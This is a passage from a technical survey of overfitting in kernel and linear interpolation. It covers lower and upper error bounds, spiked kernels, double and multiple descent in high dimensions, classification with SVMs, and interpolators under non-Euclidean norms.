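3. **The curve can't leave a noisy label quickly.** A Sobolev inequality bounds how far f can move within a distance r of xᵢ:

   |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|^p ≤ constant · r^(kp−d) · (p-th power of the norm of f near xᵢ)

The neighbourhoods don't overlap, so their shares of the norm add up to at most about g^p·n^(kp/d), and a typical noisy point has a share of about g^p·n^(kp/d−1). If r = c·n^(−1/d), the powers of n cancel and the right side becomes a constant times g^p·c^(kp−d). For small enough c, the curve stays close to the wrong label throughout a ball of radius c·n^(−1/d). Each ball has volume about c^d/n and the number of balls is proportional to n, so together they fill a fixed fraction of the space, however large n is.

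This argument extends beyond squared error to any loss that is zero only when the prediction equals the label and doesn't grow too fast. The lower bound on the excess risk is proportional to g^(−pd/(kp−d)). In three dimensions with p = k = 2, that is g^(−6), so allowing twice the minimum norm (g = 2) lowers the bound by a factor of 64. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out harmless overfitting by a curve that fits each noisy label with a very narrow spike, which requires a very large norm.

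### How large can the error become?

Showing that overfitting isn't benign leaves open whether it is tempered or catastrophic. To decide that, we need an upper bound on the noise part, which is harder to prove for real kernels.

Barzilai and Shamir (2023), in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions*, give an error bound that requires neither independent nor light-tailed features. They object that common kernels often violate both assumptions. For example, they show that for a Gaussian kernel of one particular width and one-dimensional Gaussian inputs, the third and higher moments of the i-th eigenfunction grow exponentially with i. They assume instead that, for every input, the squared length of the rescaled head coordinates and that of the tail coordinates are not far from their averages. Translation-invariant kernels satisfy this assumption, as do many kernels on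 the sphere.

For a power-law spectrum, they prove that the noise part is at most about

σ²n^(2(α−1))

up to logarithmic factors. The signal part goes to zero if the true function's parameters shrink fast enough. They call this "nearly tempered", because the exponent is small when α is close to 1. For the Laplace kernel on a sphere in d-dimensional space, it is 2/(d − 1). With a million examples and the logarithms ignored, the bound is about 16σ² for d = 11 and 1.3σ² for d = 101.

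Cheng and colleagues obtain a constant bound instead of a growing one because they assume independent, light-tailed features. The bounds differ because of the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which controls how much the interpolator can amplify noise. They show that with independent features and a power-law spectrum, this eigenvalue stays at about nλₙ, or n^(1−α). For the Laplace kernel on d-dimensional inputs, α − 1 is 1/d, so the eigenvalue would be about n^(−1/d).

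This estimate is too large for real inputs. Two inputs a small distance δ apart have almost identical rows in the kernel matrix, so its smallest eigenvalue is at most K(x, x) − K(x, x′), which is about δ/w for the Laplace kernel. The closest pair among n random inputs is typically about n^(−2/d) apart, so the smallest eigenvalue is at most about n^(−2/d). This is smaller than the independent estimate by a factor of n^(1/d) = n^(α−1). Barzilai and Shamir's bound contains the square of this factor.

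The factor reflects a real effect, but it overstates the damage when only a few pairs of points are so close. In one dimension, the bound from Cheng and colleagues allows the Laplace kernel's noise part to grow as n², but the noise part actually settles at (2/3)σ². Close pairs can do more harm with smoother kernels, as they do with the cubic spline. Cheng and colleagues also analyse light-tailed features that may depend on one another. They conclude that independence is important for guaranteeing tempered overfitting, and warn that assuming Gaussian features may oversimplify kernel regression.

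An experiment by Barzilai and Shamir suggests that the noise part diverges for some real kernels despite a power-law spectrum. They drew inputs uniformly from a disk in the plane and fitted pure noise of variance 1. Their kernel was the Gaussian process kernel of a three-layer network, which describes the outputs of a very wide network with random weights. Over 100 trials, the median noise part kept rising with n, although the spectrum predicts a constant. They plotted the median because a few trials had extreme errors, which is what close pairs would produce. A rise over a finite range of n can't prove divergence, but it is evidence against applying the tempered prediction to every kernel with a power-law spectrum.

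### Adding a spike to the kernel

Low dimension alone doesn't prevent benign overfitting. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) make kernel interpolation consistent by adding a narrow spike to an ordinary kernel. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* reports that, with suitable choices, the error can fall at the best possible rate.

To see how this works, take the kernel

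K(x, x′) + ρ·S(x, x′)

where S is 1 when x = x′ and falls to nearly zero beyond a small distance w. If w is much shorter than the distances between training inputs, S works almost like the infinitely narrow spike that Mallinar and colleagues described: at a typical new input, the prediction is nearly that of ridge regression with kernel K and penalty ρ.

If the spike has positive width, the kernel stays continuous and we can read the spike's effect from the spectrum. A kernel of width w barely varies over distances much shorter than w, so on a region of volume 1 it has about w^(−d) sizeable eigenvalues. They are nearly equal and add up to ρ, so each is about ρw^d. Beaglehole and colleagues also explain the effect in Fourier terms. A narrow spike contains all frequencies up to about 1/w in nearly equal amounts. The eigenvalues of K alone keep falling, but adding the spike keeps roughly the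 first w^(−d) of them at about ρw^d or higher.

This is the "fast decay with a floor" spectrum from earlier, with p = w^(−d) directions and a total tail variance of ρ. The earlier conditions on such a tail become

ρ ≪ n ≪ w^(−d)

The right-hand condition requires w to be much smaller than n^(−1/d). With 1,000 inputs on a unit interval, ρ = 1 and w = 10⁻⁶, the floor has about a million directions of variance 10⁻⁶. The spikes then cover about 0.1% of the interval and add about 0.001σ² to the noise part. The rest of the error comes from ridge regression on K, so ρ should be close to a good ridge penalty.

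The impossibility theorems don't apply to this kernel. Rakhlin and Zhai, for instance, allow any width, but the same width must fit both the signal and the noise. The spiked kernel has a wide component that fits the signal and a narrow one that fits the noise. Its interpolator also has a far larger Sobolev norm than interpolation requires. In one dimension, n spikes of height σ and width w have a total squared slope of about nσ²/w, compared with n²σ² for straight lines between neighboring points. The ratio, 1/(nw), grows without limit when w shrinks faster than 1/n.

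The spike must keep narrowing as n grows, because with a fixed width w the floor has a fixed number of directions, and overfitting stops being benign once n approaches that number. Haas and colleagues conclude that harmless interpolation in a fixed dimension requires unusual norms. Their construction shows that such norms exist, but a ridge penalty on K would provide most of the same benefit for prediction.

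### Interpolating without minimising a norm

Nadaraya–Watson interpolators avoid the problem differently. They weight each training label in proportion to ‖x − xᵢ‖^(−a), like the singular smoother at the start of this report, but average over all the labels instead of only those within a distance h of x. The exponent a alone therefore determines how local the average is. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* notes that Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir showed in 2025 that this method can overfit in all three ways.

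The behaviour changes at a = d, because the number of training inputs within a distance r of x grows as r^d.

- **For a < d**, distant inputs hold most of the total weight. The noise averages out, but the prediction tends to a blurred version of the true function. A classifier can then stay wrong throughout a small region surrounded by another class, even with noiseless labels. This is the catastrophic case. In regression, the squared error stays bounded, so Mallinar and colleagues' definition would make it tempered.
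- **For a = d**, each doubling of the distance adds about the same total weight, from the nearest neighbour outwards. Most of the weight eventually lies close to x but is spread over many labels, so overfitting is benign. The noise part falls only about as fast as σ²/ln n.
- **For a > d**, a few nearest neighbours hold most of the weight, and overfitting is tempered. The noise part tends to (1 − d/a)σ², which is half the noise variance at a = 2d and approaches the nearest-neighbour value, σ², as a increases.

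Overfitting is benign here only if the exponent a exactly matches the dimension. If the data lie near a surface of unknown dimension, overestimating a adds at most σ² to the error, while underestimating it can blur the true function no matter how much data there is.

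## What changes when the dimension grows with the sample size?

If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the sample size, fitting noise raises the test error by a fixed factor, which is very large when there are about as many parameters as examples. If the sample size instead grows as a power of the input dimension, common kernels can fit noise almost harmlessly, but they learn only a low-degree polynomial approximation to the true function.

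### As many parameters as examples

Suppose the covariance has p equal eigenvalues and p = γn. For γ above 1, every direction has learnability 1/γ, so E_0 = γ/(γ − 1). On labels of pure noise, the test error is therefore

σ²γ/(γ − 1)

This comes to 11σ² at γ = 1.1, 2σ² at γ = 2 and 1.11σ² at γ = 10. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves the limit for independent coordinates with slightly more than four finite moments. For γ below 1, the model is ordinary least squares, and its test error is σ²/(1 − γ). Both expressions go to infinity as γ approaches 1.

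The peak at p = n occurs because the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ, roughly (√p − √n)², approaches zero there. With 100 examples and inputs of variance 1 in each direction, this eigenvalue is about 470 for p = 1,000 but 0.24 for p = 110. At p = n, exactly one parameter vector fits the labels, and its coefficients may be very large. Each extra parameter gives the model more ways to fit the same labels, so the shortest solution gets shorter. When the labels are pure noise, its squared length falls as σ²/(γ − 1).

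The next table adds a true function whose variance is 5σ².

| γ = p/n | Noise part | Signal part | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0σ² | 0 | 1.0σ² |
| 0.9 | 9.0σ² | 0 | 9.0σ² |
| 1.1 | 10σ² | 0.5σ² | 10.5σ² |
| 1.8 | 1.3σ² | 2.2σ² | 3.5σ² |
| 10 | 0.1σ² | 4.5σ² | 4.6σ² |
| 100 | 0.01σ² | 4.95σ² | 4.96σ² |

In 2018, Belkin and coauthors called the second fall in error, after the peak, "double descent". It doesn't imply benign overfitting. In this example, the error falls to 3.5σ², still much worse than at γ = 0.5, and then climbs towards the 5σ² from always predicting zero. If the signal's variance is no larger than σ², the error keeps falling as γ grows past the peak, but the interpolator is worse than predicting zero at every γ above 1. At any fixed γ above 1, the noise part of the error stays at σ²/(γ − 1) as the sample size grows, so overfitting is tempered.

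Hastie and colleagues also describe two settings in which the second descent can go lower than the first. In one, the labels depend on features that the model lacks, so adding features improves the approximation. In the other, the inputs are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, and the error can keep falling as γ grows. This setting resembles the earlier examples with a few strong directions and a flat tail. With enough parameters, its best ridge penalty tends to zero.

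With equal eigenvalues, a tuned ridge penalty beats interpolation at every γ. When features are missing, the tuned model does best near γ = 1, where the ridgeless error peaks. The peak therefore results from too little regularisation, not from the parameter count alone.

More data can also make predictions worse when p stays fixed and n approaches it, as in the earlier example with 100,000 directions. With a kernel, this can happen several times as n grows, because the kernel's eigenvalues come in groups of very different sizes.

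### One block of eigenvalues for each polynomial degree

When inputs are distributed uniformly over a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, and the kernel K(x, x′) = h(⟨x, x′⟩/d) depends only on their inner product, the kernel's eigenfunctions are polynomials. Those of degree j all share one eigenvalue, and there are roughly d^j/j! of them: 1 constant function, d linear ones, and about d²/2 quadratic ones.

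The high-degree terms act as a ridge penalty. Two random inputs are nearly orthogonal, so t = ⟨x, x′⟩/d is only about 1/√d. If n is proportional to d, the linear approximation h(0) + h′(0)t is accurate enough for the off-diagonal entries of the kernel matrix. On the diagonal, t is 1 and the approximation omits h(1) − h(0) − h′(0). The kernel matrix is therefore close to that of a linear model plus this constant times the identity, as El Karoui proved in 2010. For h(t) = e^t, the constant is e − 2, or about 0.72.

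*Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime* (Misiakiewicz, 2022) studies larger samples, with n growing as d^ℓ. Earlier work had covered non-integer ℓ, where the kernel matrix is close to that of a polynomial kernel of degree ⌊ℓ⌋ (ℓ rounded down) plus a multiple of the identity. In that case, the interpolator is a polynomial of that degree plus a narrow spike at each training input, and the spikes add almost nothing to the test error.

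Block sizes alone are enough to bound the cost of overfitting. Let k be the number of eigenfunctions of degree at most ⌊ℓ⌋. Then k is on the order of d^⌊ℓ⌋, which is much smaller than n. The effective rank R_k is at least the size of the next block, which is much larger than n. Zhou and colleagues substitute these sizes into the bound on E_0 from their 2023 paper and conclude that the cost of overfitting is small when ℓ is not close to an integer.

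With ℓ = 1.5, for example, k is d + 1 and the next block has (d + 2)(d − 1)/2 members.

| d | n | k | Next block | Bound on the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 101 | 5,049 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 31,600 | 1,001 | 500,499 | 1.14 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,001 | 50 million | 1.04 |

The bound holds for any kernel of this type, but a particular kernel may do better. For h(t) = e^t, the formula for E_0 gives about 1.19 in the first row and 1.06 in the second.

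### Multiple descent

The cost rises when n is close to the size of a block. Suppose n equals the number of members of the degree-j block, and let ζ be the total variance of all higher degrees divided by the total variance of degree j. For large d, the lower degrees use a negligible part of the learnability budget. If each member of the block has learnability L, the higher degrees together take ζL/(1 − L) units per training example, and the budget requires

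L + ζL/(1 − L) = 1, or (1 − L)² = ζL

Then E_0 = 1/(1 − L²), which is 1.17 for ζ = 1, 2.1 for ζ = 0.1 and 5.5 for ζ = 0.01. When ζ is small, the higher degrees add little implicit ridge penalty, so the model behaves almost like the linear one at p = n.

The next table uses h(t) = e^t in 1,000 dimensions. On a sphere, this is the Gaussian kernel up to a constant factor, because ‖x − x′‖² depends only on the inner product.

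| n | Position | E_0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | size of the linear block | 1.24 |
| 31,600 | between linear and quadratic | 1.06 |
| 500,000 | size of the quadratic block | 1.38 |
| 32 million | between quadratic and cubic | 1.13 |
| 167 million | size of the cubic block | 1.50 |

Each time n passes a block, the model also learns another degree of the true function, which lowers the test error, so the error need not rise and fall in the same way. Misiakiewicz finds that the error falls in steps, with a peak at an integer ℓ only if ζ is small enough or the signal of degree ℓ is weak enough compared with the noise. Several such peaks produce "multiple descent", which researchers had already seen in simulations. The peaks can appear even with clean labels, because the parts of the true function above degree ℓ act as noise.

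Those parts also remain as error. For ℓ between two integers, the test error tends to

σ² + (variance of the true function above degree ⌊ℓ⌋)

With ℓ = 1.5, the kernel learns only the best linear approximation. In 100 dimensions, it needs far more than 5,000 examples to learn the quadratic part and far more than 170,000 to learn the cubic part. Overfitting is benign here relative to the best ridge model. Mallinar and colleagues instead compare against the best possible predictor, and by that standard overfitting is benign only if the true function is a polynomial of degree at most ⌊ℓ⌋.

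Misiakiewicz justifies the Gaussian-feature assumption in this regime by proving that kernel ridge regression has the same limiting test error as linear regression on independent Gaussian inputs with the same eigenvalues. In a fixed dimension, close pairs of inputs could invalidate the formula, but in high dimensions such pairs are extremely rare unless n is exponentially large in d. The proof uses another consequence of high dimension, that each low-degree polynomial depends mainly on a few coordinates. The theorem assumes a positive ridge penalty. For integer ℓ, it covers typical true functions with random high-degree coefficients, not every fixed function.

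### How slowly can the dimension grow?

Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro (2024), in *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression*, study sample sizes that grow faster than any power of d. They also ask whether changing the bandwidth with n could prevent harmful overfitting with the Gaussian kernel in a fixed dimension. All their results rely on the error formula.

In a fixed dimension, the outcome depends on how the bandwidth compares with n^(−1/(d−1)), the typical distance between neighbours on the sphere. If the bandwidth shrinks more slowly than this distance, the test error goes to infinity. If it shrinks faster, the error stays finite but is no lower in the limit than the error from predicting zero, because the fitted function is close to zero between training inputs. If the two shrink at the same rate, overfitting is tempered, but the interpolator still has a higher error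 than predicting zero when there is enough noise. Medvedev and coauthors leave open whether it can have a lower error when the noise is small. The formula is unreliable for smooth kernels in a fixed dimension, but its prediction that no bandwidth makes interpolation consistent agrees with the impossibility theorems that don't use it.

When the dimension d grows with the sample size n, the important quantity is the ratio of each block's size to the size of the block before it. This ratio is about d/j at degree j when d is much larger than j. It must be large for n to lie between the sizes of two consecutive blocks and be far from both.

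- **If d = log₂ n**, the relevant degree grows in proportion to d, and each block near n is only about 4.4 times the size of the previous one. Medvedev and colleagues show that a broad class of inner-product kernels, including the Gaussian, then can't overfit benignly.
- **If d = 2^√(log₂ n)**, the gaps keep widening. For a particular sequence of sample sizes, they find that the Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth overfits benignly, the first such example with a dimension that grows more slowly than any power of n.

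In the second case, the sample size is n = d^(log₂ d). The exponent grows with d, so the kernel eventually learns polynomials of any degree.

However, the limiting behavior appears only at very large d and n. One of the first cases in the sequence has d = 16 and n = 65,536. Polynomials of degree up to 6 on that sphere form a space of 69,768 dimensions, so n is close to using up a block and fitting noise should still harm prediction.

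### Inputs that vary more in some directions

Data drawn uniformly from a sphere vary equally in every direction, unlike most real data. Recent papers extend the theory to Gaussian inputs whose variance differs across directions, where the proofs are harder.

Kaushik, Romberg and Muthukumar (2025), in *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices*, replace d by an effective dimension, the sum of the input variances. They show that if n grows as the q-th power of this sum, the kernel matrix is close to that of a polynomial of degree at most ⌊4q/3⌋ plus a multiple of the identity. The previous general result had degree ⌊2q⌋, and the conjectured degree is ⌊q⌋. For q = 1.5, the new result gives degree 2, compared with 3 for the previous result and 1 for the conjecture. They also show that their Hermite polynomial expansion can't give a lower degree than ⌊4q/3⌋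 even when all the variances are equal, so closing the gap to ⌊q⌋ will take a different expansion.

Unequal input variances can help the kernel learn. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025) studies inputs whose i-th variance falls as i^(−α). At a given non-integer exponent, equal variances (α = 0) are the worst case for the degree of polynomial the kernel can learn. Faster decay can only raise that degree, and it helps most when the true function depends on the directions with the largest variance.

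But a fast decay also changes the kernel's spectrum. *Learning between the peaks*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of data, distinguishes weak anisotropy (α up to 1) from strong anisotropy (α above 1). It reports that in the strong case the kernel's eigenvalues fall as i^(−α), up to logarithmic factors, with the exponent inherited from the inputs. This kind of spectrum leads to tempered overfitting, even though the number of input coordinates is growing.

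### Which limit describes practice?

The earlier disagreement over what should change as the sample grows also arises for kernels. Cheng and colleagues fix the input dimension because they think the idealised assumptions of much kernel theory do not match how people use kernels. A fixed dimension fits the usual situation, where people collect more examples of the same kind. Kaushik and colleagues point out that this setting also has a well-developed theory, in which the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix approach those of the kernel operator and ridge regression can reach optimal rates.

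Misiakiewicz calls it "more realistic" to let the sample size n and dimension d both be large, with n much larger than d, than to keep them proportional. Misiakiewicz also says that the standard fixed-dimension conditions on eigenvalue decay and smoothness do not capture benign overfitting or double descent. Medvedev and colleagues add that in practice people use more input features when they have more data, and that larger budgets tend to increase both.

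The two limits can describe the same model, as they did for the earlier spectrum with a floor. In the table above, E_0 for the Gaussian kernel in 1,000 dimensions stays at or below about 1.5 up to 167 million examples. But the peaks get higher with each degree, because ζ shrinks, and the gaps between blocks get narrower. This trend is consistent with the catastrophic overfitting that the fixed-dimension theory predicts if n keeps growing while d stays at 1,000. No one will have enough data to see it, so the growing-dimension limit is the better guide for this kernel on this kind of data.

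For real data, the number of input coordinates can be a poor guide to which limit applies. MNIST has 784 pixels and 60,000 training images, so n is about d^1.65. At that sample size, the theory for the sphere, taken literally, implies that a kernel can learn only a linear function of the pixels. Yet kernels reach about 1% test error on MNIST, far below what linear models achieve. The images vary much more in some directions than in others, and many pixels hardly vary at all. If the i-th largest input variance falls faster than 1/i, the sum of the variances stays bounded however many coordinates there are. Adding pixels to such data increases d but hardly changes the spectrum, so the fixed-dimension prediction of tempered overfitting is more plausible.

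## Does the result depend on squared loss, the Euclidean norm or Gaussian data?

With other losses, norms and data distributions, benign overfitting still requires a head that captures the signal and a tail that absorbs the noise, but the conditions on the head and tail change. It can occur with a much heavier tail in classification than in regression. For norms close to ℓ_1, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, it requires far more tail directions, and for ℓ_1 itself the covariance no longer determines the outcome.

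### Only the sign matters

A linear classifier for labels of +1 and −1 predicts the sign of xᵀθ̂. Halving θ̂ would add a quarter of the signal's variance to a regression model's error, but it doesn't change the classifier's predictions. Shrinkage, the main danger of a heavy tail, therefore doesn't harm classification by itself.

Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, explain the difference in terms of "survival" and "contamination". Suppose the correct label is the sign of a single input coordinate z with variance 1. At a new input, the fitted function is

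f̂(x) = a·z + c

The survival a is the coefficient that the true feature keeps. The contamination c comes from all the other directions and has mean zero and some standard deviation s. If the task were to predict z itself, the squared error would be (1 − a)² + s², so a would have to be close to 1. For Gaussian inputs, the classifier errs with probability

(1/π) · arctan(s/a)

which depends only on the ratio of contamination to survival.

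The next table shows results from the ridge approximation for 100 examples with one signal direction of variance 1 and a million tail directions. The regression model learns from exact values of z. The classifier learns from the signs of z with 10% of them flipped, and its errors are measured against the correct signs.

| Variance of each tail direction | Signal variance lost in regression | Classification errors |
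|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.001 | 83% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 48% |

Muthukumar and colleagues prove that all three outcomes occur: success at both tasks, at classification only, and at neither. With p tail directions of variance v, contamination is about √(n/p) and survival is proportional to n/(n + pv). Success at either task requires p ≫ n. Regression also requires pv ≪ n, but classification requires only pv ≪ √(np). In the table, these limits on the tail's total variance, pv, are 100 for regression and 10,000 for classification.

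### The training loss may not matter

People usually train classifiers with the logistic or hinge loss instead of squared error. On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the support vector machine (SVM), which is the shortest θ with yᵢxᵢᵀθ ≥ 1 for every training example. The support vectors are the examples with yᵢxᵢᵀθ = 1.

Muthukumar and colleagues prove that every training example is a support vector when the tail of the covariance spectrum is heavy and wide enough. The SVM solution θ then satisfies xᵢᵀθ = yᵢ for all i, so it is the minimum-norm interpolator of the ±1 labels. This happens whenever each entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹**y** has the same sign as its label, which is guaranteed if XXᵀ is close enough to a multiple of the identity.

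The equivalence holds in the last two rows of the table but not in the first, where the signal direction alone pushes some predictions past ±1. The SVM leaves those predictions as they are, while the interpolator uses the tail to bring them back to ±1.

### Two clusters

Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*, study a different kind of classification problem. The inputs form two clusters with centres μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, and each training label is flipped with probability η. For Gaussian clusters, a classifier θ errs with probability

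Φ(−μᵀθ/√(θᵀΣθ))

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The best θ is proportional to Σ⁻¹μ.

They assume the same kind of tail as in regression, whose sum γ is large compared with nλₖ₊₁ + √(nΣλᵢ²). If no labels are flipped, the interpolator behaves like (Σ + (γ/n)I)⁻¹μ plus a noise term that doesn't depend on μ. This is close to the best classifier in the head, where the eigenvalues exceed γ/n, and proportional to μ in the tail.

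With flipped labels and a very long μ, the conditions for benign overfitting are the same as for the noise part in regression. A rough calculation shows why. Let m = μᵀθ̂. To fit example i, the variation within the clusters must supply the difference between the training label and m times the true label. A long μ makes any moderate m cheap in norm, so the interpolator chooses the value that leaves least to fit, m = 1 − 2η. What remains acts like label noise of variance 4η(1 − η). If V is the noise part of the regression error for σ² = 1, the error rate is about

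Φ(−(1 − 2η)/√(4η(1 − η)V))

Suppose 10% of the labels are flipped. In the running example with 10,000 weak directions, V is 0.06 and the error rate is below one in ten million. With only 150 weak directions, V is 1.9 and the error rate is about 17%. With 10,005 equal variances, V is 0.01 and errors are negligible, although regression lost 99% of the signal on that spectrum. For flipped labels, Tsigler and colleagues prove only that the classifier performs at least about this well, though they expect their bound to be tight.

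A regression signal in the tail is lost, but here the classifier can be arbitrarily accurate even when μ lies entirely in the tail of Σ, because μ is part of the inputs. Their overall covariance is Σ + μμᵀ, so a long μ creates its own high-variance direction.

### Adding a bias term

Most of this theory omits the intercept that people nearly always include in practice. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, includes it by giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1. This adds 1 to the inner product of every pair of inputs, so the inputs are no longer nearly orthogonal unless their norms are large enough to make the added 1 negligible.

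Kondo studies the SVM under Hashimoto and coauthors' assumptions, which allow heavy-tailed inputs. Overfitting can still be benign, but the proof requires the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ to be at least a threshold between about n² and n³, depending on how often inputs are unusually short or long. Label noise multiplies this threshold by 1/η. If all the variances equal 1, the conditions without an intercept are already stricter, so adding an intercept changes nothing.

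The extra condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Kondo suggests it may be an artefact of the proof. This seems likely, at least for the factor 1/η. Kondo attributes that factor to high label noise, but it is largest when very few labels are flipped. Multiplying all the inputs by a large enough constant also satisfies the extra condition without affecting the other conditions, which don't depend on scale.

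### Bounding every interpolator at once

A more general approach avoids formulas for a particular interpolator and instead bounds the error of every interpolator whose norm is below some limit. For Gaussian inputs, *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* proves that, with high probability, every interpolator of length at most B has a test error of at most about

B²γ/n

To see where this comes from, let u be the parameter error θ − θ* with each coordinate multiplied by √λᵢ. The test error is then ‖u‖² + σ², and θ interpolates exactly when Zu = **ε**, where Z is an n × d matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers. A theorem by Gordon makes it possible to replace Z by two Gaussian vectors, g with n entries and h with d entries. The condition becomes

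‖ ‖u‖g − **ε** ‖ ≤ hᵀu

The square of the left side is about n(‖u‖² + σ²), which is n times the test error, so the test error is at most about (hᵀu)²/n. For parameter vectors of length up to B, hᵀu is at most about B times the typical length of an input. Treating the head separately replaces the squared input length in the resulting bound with the tail sum γ.

If the tail is wide enough, the shortest interpolator has length at most about ‖θ*‖ + σ√(n/γ). Substituting this for B gives the earlier bound (σ + ‖θ*‖√(γ/n))² and the effective-rank conditions. In the running example with ‖θ*‖ = σ, the bound is 1.21σ², ignoring error terms that vanish only as n grows, and the actual test error is about 1.06σ². The result also covers algorithms that don't find the shortest interpolator. If an interpolator's length is at most 1 + ε times the length bound above, its test error is at most about (1 + ε)²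 times the test-error bound.

### Bounds that must fail

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, prove that bounds on the excess risk can be far too loose when they depend only on the fitted predictor, the sample size and the allowed probability of failure. Their result covers every such bound that holds for all distributions with sufficiently light tails and grows by at most a constant factor when the sample size at most doubles. For each of these bounds, they construct problems with Gaussian inputs where the minimum-norm interpolator's excess risk is at most of order 1/√n, but for most n the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

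The proof compares two situations that produce the same predictors. In the first, training and test inputs come from a fixed pool whose size is a constant multiple of n. If an input appears only once in training, the interpolator fits its noisy label exactly and predicts that label whenever the input appears in testing. If there are as many training draws as inputs in the pool, about 37% of the inputs appear exactly once, so the excess risk is at least about 0.37σ². In the second, every input is a fresh Gaussian draw and overfitting is benign.

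When an input appears several times in training, the interpolator depends only on the average of its labels. Bartlett and Long average the label noise in the second situation in the same way. Once repeated inputs are merged, the two kinds of training set have the same distribution, and so do the fitted predictors. A bound that is large enough for the first situation must therefore be far too large for the second. Merging reduces the sample size, so Bartlett and Long need to limit how fast the bound can grow.

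The two results are compatible because the bound in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* also relies on the training error being zero. In the first situation, repeated inputs usually have conflicting labels, so no function fits them all and the bound doesn't apply. The bound also assumes Gaussian inputs, which rules out a finite pool. A norm can therefore help explain benign overfitting, but only together with information about the data.

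### Other norms

Gradient descent from zero finds the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm, but other algorithms favour other norms. In some settings, the optimiser Adam minimises the ℓ_∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value of any coefficient. The ℓ_p norm of θ is (Σᵢ|θᵢ|^p)^(1/p). Unless p = 2, this norm changes when the axes rotate, so the conditions below use the variances of the input coordinates instead of eigenvalues along arbitrary directions.

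In their 2026 paper, Barzilai and Shamir show that a head and a tail play much the same roles for every p > 1. Suppose the head leaves residuals **r** on the training labels. By convex duality, the smallest ℓ_p norm of tail parameters that fit them is

the maximum of **r**ᵀt over all t with ‖Wᵀt‖_q ≤ 1

where W holds the tail coordinates and 1/p + 1/q = 1. Each entry of Wᵀt is a sum of n independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is roughly Gaussian if no single entry of t dominates. With enough tail coordinates, ‖Wᵀt‖_q is then close to a constant κ times the Euclidean length of t, and the maximum is about ‖**r**‖/κ. So even though the interpolator minimises a different norm, the cost of fitting the residuals depends on their Euclidean length. It therefore fits the head approximately by least squares.

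For k head coordinates and N tail coordinates of variance v, all independent and sub-Gaussian, overfitting is benign if k ≪ n and

v · N^(2/q) · k^max(2/p − 1, 0) ≪ n ≪ N^min(2/q, 1)

up to logarithmic factors, provided that the signal lies in the head and has bounded norm. For p = 2, this is the familiar vN ≪ n ≪ N. As p approaches 1, the tail has to be much wider. With 100 examples, N must be well above 1,000 for p = 1.5 and well above 10¹¹ for p = 1.1.

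Adamczak and colleagues allow unequal variances λⱼ in the tail and find counterparts of R_k and the tail sum for finite p > 1. Up to constants that depend on p, these are

R = (Σλⱼ^(q/2))²/Σλⱼ^q and G = (Σλⱼ^(q/2))^(2/q)

The noise that the tail absorbs adds at most about σ²n/R to the error. G measures how strongly the tail shrinks the signal and must be small compared with n. The next table gives both quantities for a tail of 10,000 coordinates with variances 1/j.

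| Norm | R | G |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ_1.5 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| ℓ_2 | 58 | 9.8 |
| ℓ_4 | 1,100 | 490 |

A larger p makes better use of an uneven tail to spread the noise but shrinks the signal more.

Their proof also requires n to be at most a small multiple of a third quantity. For p ≤ 2, this quantity is G divided by the largest tail variance, and it equals r_k when p = 2. Because of this requirement, the theorem doesn't cover variances that fall as j^(−α) with α above 2/q, which is 1 for the Euclidean norm, 0.67 for p = 1.5 and 0.18 for p = 1.1. The conditions are only sufficient, so overfitting might still be benign for some steeper spectra. The theorem doesn't need Gaussian data, but it requires the input coordinates to have slightly more than 4 finite moments for the Euclidean norm and slightly more than 22 for p = 1.1.

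### Why ℓ_1 is different

For Gaussian inputs, the minimum-ℓ_1 interpolator can overfit benignly. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* proved this for a tail whose size grows faster than exponentially in n. Later work cited by Barzilai and Shamir found that with d coordinates of equal variance, the excess risk falls only as σ²/ln(d/n) when the labels are pure noise. If we ignore constants, reducing the excess risk to 0.01σ² would take about 10⁴³ coordinates per example.

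Barzilai and Shamir prove that benign overfitting can fail if the inputs aren't Gaussian. In their example, the true function is zero, the head is one coordinate equal to ±1, and each tail coordinate is s or −s with equal probability. There are so many tail coordinates that, with high probability, every possible pattern of n signs appears among them in the training data. If M is the largest residual in absolute value, the vector of residuals is M times a weighted average of sign patterns, so the smallest ℓ_1 norm of tail coefficients that fit the residuals is M/s.

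The interpolator's head coefficient thus keeps the largest residual small, not the sum of squares, so a few extreme noise values can determine it. For a suitable light-tailed noise distribution, the excess risk is at least σ²(ln n)/9 with probability at least 1/5. This bound grows without limit as n increases, but it exceeds σ² only above about 8,100 examples. Overfitting is benign for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance and dimension, so the spectrum alone can't determine the outcome.

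The construction is extreme, since even 100 examples would require more than 10³² coordinates. However, the ℓ_1 interpolator predicted clearly worse than the ℓ_2 and ℓ_∞ ones when Barzilai and Shamir fitted 75 noisy observations of cos(3z) with 2,000 of the dependent cosine features described earlier. Their theorems don't cover these features.

### When variance doesn't mark the signal

Unlike minimizing the Euclidean norm, minimizing a norm close to ℓ_1 can find a sparse signal, one that depends on few coordinates, even if all the variances are equal.

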